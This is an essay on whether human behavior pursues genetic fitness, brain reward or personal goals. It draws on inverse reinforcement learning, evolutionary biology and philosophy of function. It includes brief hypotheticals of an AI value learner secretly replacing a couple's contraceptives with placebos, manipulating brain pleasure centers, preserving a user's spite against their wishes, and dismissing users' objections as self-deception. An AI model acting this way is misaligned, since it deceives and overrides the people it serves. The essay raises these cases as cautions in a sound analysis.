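# Genetic fitness, brain reward or personal goals: what human behavior should be read as pursuing

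## Three rewards that fit the same human behavior

An observer can read the same human behavior at three levels, as pursuing genetic fitness, brain reward or personal goals. A biologist may say that the behavior serves inclusive fitness, meaning an individual's effect on the reproduction of itself and its relatives, weighted by relatedness. A neuroscientist may say that it earns reward in the brain, above all primary reward. Inherited circuitry fixes primary rewards, such as sweetness or the absence of pain, whereas the cues that predict them are learned. The person doing the behaving will usually mention neither fitness nor brain reward, and will instead name a goal that they think is worth pursuing and would give as a reason for acting.

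Usually nobody has to choose between these three rewards. The choice matters in practice when someone builds a value learner, an AI system that infers what a person wants and acts on that inference. Such a system needs a definite answer to what the person is pursuing, and an answer at one level can lead it to do things that an answer at another level would rule out.

### Reward, value, policy and planner

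The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Suppose a walker reaches a fork where the left path runs through a patch of nettles to a lake and the right path ends at a café. The walker's reward function gives −3 for the nettles, 10 for the lake, 4 for the café and 0 for everything else.

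Rewards score single moments, and the walker has to choose between futures. For that the walker needs a value function. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a situation as the expected sum of the rewards from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

If γ is 0.9, the nettles have a value of −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 and the café has a value of 4, so the nettles are the better place to head for even though they sting. A walker new to the valley doesn't know these values and must estimate them from experience. In an animal or a trained machine, the value function is that learned estimate.

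A policy is a rule saying what the agent does in each situation, here "at the fork, go left". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for the function that turns rewards into a policy. They write p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. Given the walker's rewards, a planner that adds up all future rewards outputs "go left", while one that looks only one step ahead compares −3 with 4 and outputs "go right".

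Suppose an observer who cannot see the numbers watches the walker go to the café. The walker may plan well and not care much for lakes, or may love lakes but be too short-sighted to get past the nettles. A helpful guide would leave the first kind of walker alone but help the second through the nettles.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, one use Russell had in mind was modeling human and animal behavior, which is hard to specify by hand. Russell also argued that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. If a landslide closes the left path,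 the policy "go left" no longer helps the walker, but a reward of 10 for reaching the lake is still a reason to look for another route.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) supplied methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, and named two uses for it. One was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert. The other was finding "the reward function being optimized by a natural system". Humans are natural systems, and the phrase implies that there is one such function to find.

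In the simplest case the observer knows the agent's whole policy and knows how each action changes the situation. Ng and Russell proved exactly which reward functions then fit. Label the action that the agent takes in each situation 1. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out, a reward function R makes that policy optimal if and only if, for every alternative action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

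Here P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under action 1 and under the alternative, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of every situation. In every situation, the agent's action must lead to situations at least as valuable, on average, as those any other available action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because it makes all policies equally good. Many more plausible rewards also meet it. Ng and Russell chose among them with rules of thumb, preferring rewards that make the observed action much better than the next-best one and that are nonzero in only a few situations.

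The method works well on bounded tasks. Arora and Doshi describe a project in which engineers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight from recorded data, then used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers. Other researchers have used the method to predict taxi routes. The choice between genetic fitness, brain reward and personal goals hardly comes up in such cases, because everyone involved means the same thing by flying a maneuver well. It becomes relevant when the task is to learn what a person wants in general.

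### Ultimate and proximate explanations

Biologists have long accepted that one behavior can have several true explanations. The zoologist Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of August 25, and listed four causes that he considered equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting nearby, the warbler has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to the cues for migration. The days had shortened past a certain point, and a cold air mass had come through that day. Mayr called the short days and the cold air proximate causes, because they set off the behavior in this bird now. He called the lack of winter food and the inherited constitution ultimate causes, because natural selection built them into the bird over thousands of generations.

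A full account needs both kinds, and Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology came from one side talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. As an example, he quoted the physiologist Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb countered with the discovery that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any age, even when it is far too young to live on land. That discovery is about how legs grow, so it has no bearing on why frogs have them.

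In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded the distinction into four questions. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, groups them into two pairs. A proximate explanation covers a trait's mechanism and its development in the individual, while an evolutionary one covers the trait's history and how its variations have affected fitness. For a taste for dessert, the questions would be what sugar does on the tongue and in the brain, how a child comes to like some sweets more than others, how far back in human ancestry the taste goes, and how it benefited the ancestors who had it. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on human evolution, repeats Tinbergen's point that the answers complement one another, and adds that many apparent disputes disappear once the parties see that they are answering different questions. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory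 and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, likewise argue that a proper understanding of human behavior requires both ultimate explanations of why a behavior exists and proximate explanations of how it works.

Fitness belongs to ultimate explanation. Brain reward and personal goals both belong to proximate explanation, since the pleasure of the dessert and the decision to order it are both part of how the behavior comes about, so Mayr's distinction doesn't separate them. An ultimate explanation also doesn't imply that the animal has a corresponding goal. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, an article on how biologists talk about purpose, observes that on Mayr's account a warbler's migration can make sense without the warbler having reproduction as its goal. It is enough that its ancestors migrated and left offspring.

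All three levels of explanation can therefore be true at once. But a machine acting on someone's behalf has to choose which one to target, because raising the person's fitness, activating their reward circuits and helping them do what they are trying to do often require different actions.

### One couple at three levels

Suppose a couple uses contraception, enjoys sex, and finishes most dinners with dessert. A value learner has an accurate record of all this, and its only objective is to help them.

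If the value learner reads the record at the level of fitness, it infers that the couple are trying to leave descendants and help their relatives leave some, with a niece counting half as much as a daughter. Sex is a sensible way to do that, but contraception is a mistake because it stops sex from producing children. The value learner has to attribute this mistake to a fault in the planner, which follows an appetite that reliably led to children before contraceptives existed. Eating dessert is a smaller mistake of the same kind, if the taste for it dates from times when sugar was scarce. Some contraception might still make sense on this reading, since children born a few years apart may do better than children born every year. A helpful machine would try to correct the couple's mistake by arguing for a baby and finding a good nursery, and it might replace the pills with placebos if nobody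 had told it to stop at persuasion.

On the brain-reward reading, the couple are pursuing sweetness and sexual pleasure. Taking the pills is not a mistake, because contraception lets them have the pleasure without losing sleep to a baby. Their mistakes are the rewards they fail to collect, such as a dessert skipped out of guilt, unless skipping it improves their health enough to bring them more reward overall. The helpful machine brings better desserts, up to the point where illness would take away more reward than the sugar adds. It also has a reason to look for shortcuts. If the signal in the brain is what counts, a drug or an electrode might produce more of it than any dinner could. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) mentions direct manipulation of the brain's pleasure centers as one option for a machine built to maximize positive human emotion.

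The couple would say that they like being close to each other, that they do not want a child this year, and that the lemon tart is very good. If those goals are the target, contraception is a success. The mistakes are ones the couple would admit, such as forgetting a pill or taking a second helping after resolving to cut down on sugar. The machine renews the prescription and stops suggesting tart if they have asked it to. If they decide next year that they want a child, it helps with that instead.

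The forgotten contraceptive pill shows how much the three rewards differ. Forgetting it is the couple's clearest mistake given their own goals, but it may be the only thing they did all month that served their genetic fitness. It makes little difference to brain reward until there is a baby.

Each reading can account for all of the observed behavior, because a planner can be chosen to explain whatever does not fit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some planner will connect any reward function to any behavior. Soares also uses contraception, to make a point about machines. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent, and a machine could likewise understand what its makers intended without being moved to do it. The example shows that people keep their own goals after learning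 about fitness, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem about which of the three rewards they pursue, because someone already convinced that fitness is the real target would attribute that to the planner too.

### The choice comes before the learning

A value learner meets the couple with part of the answer already built in. In the standard setup, designers model the observed human as an agent in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of getting from one situation to the next, a discount factor and a reward function. In the classical version the designers supply everything except the reward function, and they usually supply its form as well. A common form is a weighted sum of features:

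R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Each φ measures something about the situation or the action, and the algorithm finds only the weights w. If the features are sugar on the tongue and sexual pleasure, the algorithm can explain the couple's behavior only in terms of brain reward. If they are an evening together and no child this year, it will explain the behavior in terms of the couple's own goals. If the only feature is the number of surviving descendants, an algorithm that assumes good planning will probably give it a negative weight, implying that the couple dislike descendants. To get the fitness reading, the designers must also fix that weight as positive and attribute the couple's choices to bad planning. Whoever writes the list of features and the model of the planner therefore largely decides, before any data come in, whether the behavior is read as pursuing fitness, brain reward or personal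 goals.

Later versions of the method improve it in other ways but leave this ambiguity unresolved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaces the passive observer with a partner. A human and a robot play a game in which the human's reward function determines both players' payoffs, but only the human knows that function. This clears up an early confusion, since a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should fetch the coffee, not want it itself. It also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask. But at the start of the game, the human observes a parameter, θ, that represents "the human's internal reward function", and the designers must decide beforehand what θ stands for. "Internal" could equally well describe a brain circuit or a personal goal. Fitness would need a somewhat different game, because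 people don't start out knowing how their choices will affect their descendants and relatives.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the human. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for extending the method, notes that they often leave unspecified how raw observations become a record of human actions. A camera in the dining room records two moving bodies, and someone must then decide whether the actor is the person, a reward system inside the person, or a line of genes that runs through parents and children. Soares's idea of marking off part of a machine's world-model as the "model of the operator" also requires someone to choose which part to mark. Researchers tend to make such decisions in passing. Armstrong and Mindermann, who write about what observation cannot settle, give fitness half a sentence, saying that human goals are certainly not roughly the same as evolution's.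 They may well be right, but they assume this rather than derive it from any behavior.

Those who do argue about the choice disagree widely. Some hold that human behavior serves inclusive fitness, and that behaviors such as contraception result from old mechanisms misfiring in new surroundings. A related view holds that people's purposes derive from the prior interests of their genes. Others favor the brain's reward signals, arguing that learning works to increase these signals and that goals are only the ways a brain has found to get them. Defenders of a person's own goals answer that wanting something means representing it as worth pursuing, whatever produced that representation. Some biologists and psychologists deny that people pursue fitness at all, and describe them as adaptation-executers, organisms that run inherited mechanisms whether or not these now raise their fitness. One could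 also hold that no fact about behavior singles out one level, so the choice has to rest on what the value learner is for and whom it ought to serve.

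## The case that human behavior serves inclusive fitness

In *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics*, the zoologist Richard Alexander identifies a person's best interest with reproductive success, rather than with happiness or survival, as most writers on self-interest have done. In his account, pleasures exist only because they led people to reproduce in the surroundings where the pleasures evolved. He describes growing up, making friends who return favors and gaining power as ways to accumulate resources, and helping children and other relatives as a way to distribute them. He treats all of human culture as the cumulative result of everyone who has ever lived doing this, often in competition with one another.

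Natural selection is the only process known to build complex traits, and it favors traits whose genes leave more copies than their alternatives do. Human appetites, emotions and ways of learning are complex traits, so on this view they must have helped to copy the genes of the people who had them. One difficulty is that people often help others to their own detriment, which ought to leave fewer copies of the helper's genes.

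### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favors help that leaves the helper with fewer offspring. Suppose that people come in pairs of relatives, and that a gene makes its carriers help their partner. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by c and increases the partner's by b. To keep the algebra simple, suppose each person has a single copy of either the helping gene or an alternative that does nothing. Let p be the share of people who have the helping gene.

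Relatedness, r, is the probability that the two partners inherited their copies from the same recent ancestor. If they did, the copies are alike. If they didn't, the partner is no more likely to be a helper than anyone else. So a helper's partner is a helper with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a non-helper's partner is one with probability (1 − r)p. If everyone would otherwise have one offspring, the average numbers of offspring are:

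Helpers: 1 − c + b[r + (1 − r)p]

Non-helpers: 1 + b(1 − r)p

The difference between the two is rb − c. The helping gene therefore spreads whenever relatedness times benefit exceeds cost (rb > c), which is Hamilton's rule. The share p cancels out, so in this simple case the condition is the same whether helpers are rare or common.

Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, because a gene copy that one of them got from a parent had an even chance of going to the other as well. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, because sharing a copy depends on three such even chances. Suppose a woman can spend her savings on her own household or give them to a relative who needs them more. If she gives them away, she can expect to have 0.2 fewer children and the relative 0.5 more. If the relative is her sister, that gain counts as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of a child of her own, which is more than the 0.2 she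 loses, so selection favors giving. If the relative is a cousin, the gain counts as only 0.125 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06, so selection favors keeping the money. The cousin would have to gain more than 1.6 children for selection to favor giving.

The rule suggests a way to score an individual as well as a gene. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have had without any help, minus those it loses through its own actions, plus the extra offspring others have because of its help, each weighted by relatedness. For the woman who gives to her sister, it is 1 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05. The score leaves out any children she has because someone helped her, since those already count toward the helper's score. Inclusive fitness also helps explain animals that never breed, such as sterile workers in an insect colony, which can score highly through the sisters and brothers they help the queen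 raise.

### Individuals as maximizers

Hamilton's rule is about which genes spread. Reading behavior as pursuing inclusive fitness requires the further claim that individuals behave as if they were choosing whatever gives them the most of it. The "as if" is essential because nobody supposes that an ant, for example, calculates its inclusive fitness.

The biologist Alan Grafen made the best-known formal argument linking natural selection to the maximization of inclusive fitness. He compared the equations for how gene frequencies change with an optimization problem, which has a set of available actions and a quantity to maximize. In 2006 he argued that the two correspond when that quantity is inclusive fitness. If every individual is already doing the best it can, selection does not change gene frequencies, and if some are doing better than others, selection favors the genes associated with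 doing better. His argument assumes that costs and benefits simply add together, so that the help one individual gives is worth the same whatever the recipient is doing.

In his 2018 book on agents and goals in evolution, the philosopher Samir Okasha asked when it is reasonable to treat an organism as an agent with fitness as its goal. His main condition is unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits must work together toward one end. A human body mostly meets this condition, because nearly all of its genes can reach the next generation only if the body reproduces. The condition can fail where genes are passed on in different ways. For example, mitochondrial genes pass only through mothers, so a mitochondrial mutation that harms sons does not directly reduce its own transmission.

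Other theorists rejected the idea that individuals maximize inclusive fitness. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, call inclusive fitness "a limited concept" that exists for only a small subset of evolutionary processes. Their main objection is that the effects of individuals' actions do not always add up. If two brothers can launch a boat together but neither can move it alone, there is no natural way to divide the catch into the part that each brother caused. A hostile blog post, *Nowak and Wilson are at it again!* (2013), quotes their conclusion that evolution does not in general maximize inclusive fitness "or any other quantity", and objects that optimization models can represent any dynamical system. But if any process can be written as the maximization of something, then writing evolution that way is no evidence that it maximizes inclusive fitness.

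As Birch and Okasha (2015) recount, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson attacked Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness in *Nature* in 2010. The following year, 137 researchers signed a rebuttal accusing the three of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. Further critiques followed, and the theory's status remained unsettled.

*When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2020) goes a long way toward settling that question mathematically. Lehmann and Rousset prove that when a population is in an uninvadable state, meaning that any rare new variant dies out, a version of inclusive fitness is at its maximum. But this version belongs to a gene and is an average over all its carriers in a given class, such as queens or workers. The average depends on how many relatives those carriers live among, which in turn depends on what earlier carriers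 did. For instance, a gene that makes people stay near home can surround its later carriers with kin. No single individual controls that, so in general an individual can't be maximizing this quantity.

The individual version holds again when selection is weak, meaning that the variants differ only slightly in their effects on fitness. The influence of earlier generations on who lives with whom can then be ignored, and Lehmann and Rousset show that each individual will appear to maximize its own inclusive fitness, given what everyone else is doing. They see this as support for the usual practice in behavioral ecology, and point out that Newton's mechanics is also an approximation, yet engineers used it to land people on the moon.

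The comparison is fair, but the approximation holds only where a population is close to an uninvadable state. That is a reasonable guess for a species whose surroundings have stayed much the same for thousands of generations, but a doubtful one for people with pensions and contraceptives. A 2014 review by Andrew Bourke of attempts to measure rb − c in nature found only a weak tendency for it to be positive. Lehmann and Rousset reply that this is consistent with the theory, because the difference should be about zero near an uninvadable state, where selection has already made the easy improvements. They recommend measuring rb, the part of the effect that comes through relatives.

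### Interests that people don't know they have

Unlike ants, people can say what they are pursuing, and they seldom mention genes, which raises a problem for applying the theory to them. Alexander (1987), in *The Biology of Moral Systems*, accepts that most people would give wrong answers if asked what their interests are in general, even though they often know exactly which option suits them in a particular case. He does not think this counts against the theory, because biologists work out the interests of other species without asking them, and because nobody could have evolved to aim consciously at copying genes when genes were unknown until the twentieth century.

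Alexander also argues against the most natural alternative, that living things are built to survive. People take many risks that have nothing to do with staying alive, mostly to gain status, resources or mates, and members of most species live less than a year. If selection had favored survival for its own sake, he reasons, a process that could produce giant squid and honeybees should easily have produced a few species whose members live for a million years.

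Alexander applies this idea even to moral teaching. He suggests that parents who say they teach children to be honest are really teaching them which deceptions other people will forgive and which will have serious consequences. He predicts that parents will punish a child less for cheating as such than for cheating close relatives, cheating friends who have much to offer the family, or cheating so clumsily that the child is sure to get caught. This prediction could be checked, and he proposes a general test of the same kind, which is to see whether people who have never heard of the predictions behave as the theory predicts.

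The test is less strict than it sounds, because Alexander allows that reproductive success may now have "surrogates". He also allows that behavior which lowers fitness, such as overeating sugar, usually makes sense given the surroundings in which its underlying mechanisms evolved. Each allowance is plausible, but together they can make the theory fit any behavior, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner can be chosen to fit any behavior to any reward. The theory is most open to refutation where surroundings have changed least and people can't easily separate sex from having children.

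Human behavioral ecologists have often worked in such places. They count people's children and ask whether the choices people make under local conditions tend to raise the number. One of the most famous and most disputed of these studies was published in *Science* in 1988 by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who had worked among the Yanomamö of the Amazon since 1964. He compared 137 men who had gone through the ritual that follows a killing, known as *unokai*, with 243 men who had not. The *unokai* averaged 4.91 children and 1.63 wives, compared with 1.59 children and 0.63 wives for the other men. Much of that gap came from age, since older men have had more time both to kill and to have children. Among men over 40, the gap was smaller but still large: the *unokai* averaged 6.99 children and the other men 4.19.

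Chagnon's figures fit the idea that men take deadly risks because, on average, those risks led to descendants. But the anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that headmen tend both to have killed and to have several wives, and that counting only living men leaves out killers who died young in revenge attacks. Stephen Beckerman and colleagues studied the Waorani of Ecuador, another people with a long history of revenge killing, and reported in 2009 that the more warlike men had fewer children who survived to reproductive age. So violence does not reliably lead to more descendants, even in societies with many similarities. Even where killers do have more children, that doesn't show they killed in order to have them, since a man may kill from grief or anger.

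### When selection acts on preferences

Alexander infers people's interests from what selection favors. Economists have asked more exactly which preferences selection will leave people with, if people inherit preferences and then choose what they prefer. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews three decades of models that address this question. In these models, people's preferences determine what they do, which in turn determines how many offspring they have. Selection in the models often doesn't favor people who want to maximize their own fitness.

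Suppose that two unrelated people fish in the same lake, and that each one's fishing leaves less for the other. If one puts in effort x and the other puts in effort y, the first has fitness

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²

Two people who each want to maximize their own fitness both settle on an effort of 4, and each has a fitness of 16. Suppose one of them is instead paired with a spiteful person, who values their own fitness minus half of the other person's. Each can see the other's preferences and chooses the effort they like best given the other's effort.

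| Who is fishing | Effort | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Two fitness-maximizers | 4 each | 16 each |
| Spiteful person, with a fitness-maximizer | 4.52 | 16.02 |
| Fitness-maximizer, with a spiteful person | 3.87 | 14.98 |
| Two spiteful people | 4.44 each | 14.81 each |

The spiteful person fishes harder than is good for their own fitness, given what the other is doing. But the other anticipates this and cuts back, which more than makes up for the extra effort. While spiteful people are rare, they nearly always meet fitness-maximizers, so they average about 16.02, compared with 16 for fitness-maximizers, and begin to spread. They do worse when they meet one another, and this much spite is not evolutionarily stable. Among preferences that put some fixed weight on the other person's fitness, the stable weight in this game is −0.2. When everyone has that weight, everyone has a fitness of about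 15.6, a little lower than if nobody were spiteful.

By the same logic, selection favors kindness in games where one person's effort makes the other's more productive. A generous partner works harder, and the other responds by working harder too. When this productivity effect is as strong as the crowding effect in the lake, the stable weight is +1/3. Alger suggests that families in different regions may have inherited different degrees of generosity for this reason. Whale hunting in the Arctic rewarded teamwork, while in farm work one relative's labor more often replaced another's.

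These results require people to see what others want. If they can't, a preference no longer buys any concessions, and between unrelated partners fitness-maximizers resist invasion by anyone who would behave differently. Between relatives the winner is someone whom Alger calls *Homo moralis*, with preferences of the form

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)w(x, y) + κw(x, x)

The first term is the person's own fitness given what both people actually do. The second is the fitness the person would have if the other person did the same thing, which resembles Kant's test of what would happen if everyone acted this way. In *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, Alger and Lehmann find that when preferences are hidden, the weight κ generally evolves to equal relatedness, so for full siblings it would be 1/2.

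This differs from caring about a sibling half as much as about oneself. Suppose two siblings each get 1 from hunting hare. They would get 3 each if both hunted stag, but a lone stag hunter gets nothing. An altruist who gives the sibling's fitness half the weight of their own has no reason to switch alone, since switching would lose the hare and bring the sibling nothing. *Homo moralis* values switching at 1.5, which is half of the 0 it would get alone plus half of the 3 it would get if the sibling switched too. That is more than the 1 from hare, so it switches. In such games, altruists can be outcompeted by rare newcomers that could not spread among *Homo moralis*, even though Hamilton's rule may seem to favor altruism.

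In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) study a population in which people live in small groups and some of their offspring move away. Under strong selection, they find no simple, general quantity that individuals can be said to maximize. Under weak selection, they find one that combines a person's own material payoff, the payoff if everyone did the same, and how far the person's payoff exceeds the neighbors'. The third term is included because neighbors are rivals as well as relatives, and their children compete with one's own for the same few places. In groups of two where half of all offspring leave and payoffs affect only the number of offspring, relatedness between neighbors is 1/3 and the three terms have weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 2/21.

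The models support part of the fitness view, because they explain preferences by their effects on the spread of genes, as Alexander wanted. But they undermine another part, because people with such preferences want a fair hunt or want to outdo the neighbors, sometimes even when this lowers their own fitness in that instance. An observer who fitted a reward function to the spiteful person's fishing would find a weight of −1/2 on the other person's fitness. To recover fitness as the reward, the observer would have to treat the spite as an error in planning.

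Correcting spite as if it were an error could lower the spiteful person's own fitness. If the other person's effort stayed at 3.87, the spiteful person would maximize their fitness with an effort of 4.03, which would raise it from 16.02 to 16.26. A value learner that served fitness might well recommend this change. But the other person was holding back only because of the spite. Once they saw it was gone, both would settle on an effort of 4, and the formerly spiteful person's fitness would be 16, less than the original 16.02. A more capable value learner would predict this and protect the spite, perhaps even strengthen it, whether or not the person wanted to be rid of it.

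### Inherited values as stand-ins for selection

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen proposes a looser link between fitness and what people value, one that doesn't depend on any particular game. He borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for an internal mechanism that rejects a bad action before it gets the animal eliminated by natural selection. For example, an animal that spits out a berry because it tastes bitter avoids a fatal poisoning. Taste, pain, fear and curiosity are all vicarious selectors. People also have learned ones, such as beliefs and social norms, which can rule out a bad action earlier. Someone who pictures the scratches can avoid a thorny bush without touching it.

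Heylighen concludes that an organism's inborn values are its internal representation of what natural selection requires. This is a strong version of the fitness view because it treats human values as being about fitness. He admits that selectors make mistakes, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but argues that selection eliminates organisms that make such mistakes systematically. Selection can do this only if the mistakes persist for many generations, which leaves open the objection that modern people are adaptation-executers.

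Heylighen's account also makes it harder to write fitness down as a reward function. In his view, the selectors work on different aspects of a situation and over different stretches of time, and their results are never combined into a single score. Conscious thought settles conflicts between them by something like a discussion, which lets a person choose a goal that goes well beyond present needs. If he is right, a value learner would find no single inherited quantity behind human choices, even though selection produced every part of the system.

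### From describing people to serving them

The arguments so far concern what human behavior does or once did. Their main defenders do not make the separate claim that a machine ought to serve people's inclusive fitness. Alexander explicitly rejects the idea that whatever biology finds to be so ought to be so, which he attributes to Julian Huxley (1947) and Wolfgang Wickler (1972). Huxley and Wickler come closest in this debate to supporting the claim about machines, but they were writing about human ethics, decades before inverse reinforcement learning existed. Heylighen does write about machines, but he says the real task is to make language models apply the ethical values they have learned from people. He does not propose that they raise anyone's fitness.

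When Alexander writes that a person "should" treat others so as to maximize inclusive fitness, he puts the word in quotation marks and is describing how moral rules have worked in the past. He expects people to be able to do something else once they understand where their conflicts come from. He quotes with approval the journalist Albert Rosenfeld's hope that such knowledge will let people work for themselves instead of for their genes. In the same essay, Alexander says that evolutionary understanding is of little help in choosing ethical goals.

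Alexander uses "interests" to mean what human lifetimes evolved to accomplish, while in ordinary speech a person's interests are what would be good for that person. Confusing these meanings is the easiest way to slide from the first claim to the second. If a person's interests are reproductive, and a helpful machine serves a person's interests, it seems to follow that the machine should serve reproduction, but "interests" has Alexander's meaning in the first premise and the ordinary one in the second. Someone who wants the conclusion has to argue that the two are the same, and nothing in Hamilton's rule or the models of evolved preferences bears on that.

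The slide would be especially risky in a machine because Alexander also holds that people have evolved to reject reproductive goals whenever they consider them consciously. A value learner built on that theory would predict that its users will object, and it could attribute every objection to self-deception. If the couple told it that they did not want a child this year, it would treat their statement as confirming its assumptions about them.

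## The case that people's purposes come from their genes

Alexander's sense of "interests" would be easier to connect to the ordinary one if people got their purposes from their genes, as a tool gets its purpose from its maker. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that they do. He compared a human being to a robot whose builder lies frozen inside it. His argument relies on his earlier theory of how people predict complicated things, and on adaptationism, the approach in biology that explains organisms' traits mainly as good designs produced by natural selection.

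### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. Suppose the player has just left a queen undefended.

To predict the machine's move from the physical stance, the opponent would start with its exact physical state and use the laws of nature to follow the current through every circuit. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly take the physical stance when something breaks. For example, they can predict that an unplugged computer will not move without understanding chess.

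From the design stance, the opponent would predict the computer's move by reading its program. If the program searches two moves ahead, counts the pieces and picks the move with the best count, the computer will take the queen, provided every part works as designed. The prediction doesn't depend on what the circuits are made of.

From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the computer as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are, then works out the most rational move, which is again to take the queen. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already so complex that even their designers could predict them only this way. He considered the choice of stance a practical matter that doesn't depend on whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires.

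The stances give different predictions when the design has a flaw. Suppose that taking the queen would get the computer checkmated four moves later. Someone using the intentional stance would predict that the computer will leave the queen alone. Someone who has read the program knows that it looks only two moves ahead and will take the queen. Inverse reinforcement learning automates the intentional stance, and a planner that includes mistakes adds some of the design stance.

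But taking the design stance requires knowing what the design is for. In a chess variant called losing chess, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. A program that gives away its queen is faulty if its author meant it for ordinary chess, but may be excellent if its author meant it for losing chess. We can ask the program's author which game they had in mind, but a human appetite for sugar has no author to ask.

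Dennett proposes that natural selection can fill this gap. He imagines travelers who land on a distant planet and find strange things that move about, multiply and decay. If the travelers have reason to believe that these things evolved by natural selection, they can assume that the creatures mostly respond to their surroundings in ways that help them survive and multiply. Then they can work out what the creatures need, what the creatures must notice to get it, and therefore what they probably want and believe.

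This looks like a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any reward can explain any behavior, given a suitable planner, because selection gives an independent reason to expect good planning toward survival. However, the desires Dennett assigns in this way are ordinary ones. He predicts that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese, because it wants to eat and avoid the cat. Selection is evidence about what the mouse wants, but the prediction doesn't require the mouse to want descendants.

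### When a benefit counts as a function

Inferring purposes from human traits also requires a way to distinguish what a trait is for from its other effects. When a fox runs repeatedly along its own tracks, its paws flatten the snow and make each trip easier. Dawkins, in *Foxes in the Show*, retells this example from the biologist George C. Williams, whose point was that fox paws unavoidably flatten snow but are not an adaptation for doing so.

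In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a 1966 book chapter, Williams sets the test that the fox's paws fail. A biologist should call an effect a function only after showing that design produced it and ruling out chance and the side effects of other adaptations. His model case is the eye, as the theologian William Paley described it. Chance is unlikely to have brought together its series of transparent lenses, a black membrane at exactly the distance where an image forms, and a large nerve running from the membrane to the brain. By the same standard, Williams lets biologists say that a turtle comes ashore in order to lay eggs, but not that a lemming runs into the water in order to kill itself.

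According to Williams, the ultimate goal of any trait that passes the test is to perpetuate the genes responsible for it as much as possible. He equates this goal with Hamilton's inclusive fitness. He also discusses the taste for sweetness, which used to lead people to ripe and nutritious fruit. On this account, the purpose of the couple's liking for lemon tart is to find ripe fruit, in order to nourish the body and ultimately copy genes.

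Philosophers have turned this idea into a definition of function. In the standard version, which Buller discusses in *Etiological theories*, a trait has the function of producing an effect if selection at some point favored the trait for producing it. By this definition, pumping is a function of the heart, but making a throbbing sound is not. According to *Function and Teleology*, a thing's function explains why it is there, just as clearing away water explains why a car has windshield wipers. Because the definition depends on past selection, a trait can keep its function after it stops being useful. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, call the eye-blink reflex an adaptation for protecting the eye because it protected the eyes of ancestors. The reflex would still be an adaptation in someone who wore goggles all day.

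### Adaptationism and its critics

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin thought that their colleagues were far too quick to assign functions to traits. Their paper *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979) takes its title from the tapering triangular spaces under the domes of St. Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on rounded arches creates such spaces whether or not the architect wants them, but the mosaics in St. Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the spaces were designed to hold mosaics. Many traits of organisms might similarly be by-products of other features.

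Gould and Lewontin complained that adaptationists break an organism into separate traits and tell a story about how selection favored each one. When a trait is less than ideal, adaptationists call it the best compromise between competing demands, so even imperfection becomes a product of adaptation. Gould and Lewontin called this reasoning "Panglossian" after Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who thought that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Gould later stressed that their paper attacked the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself, "which obviously happens".

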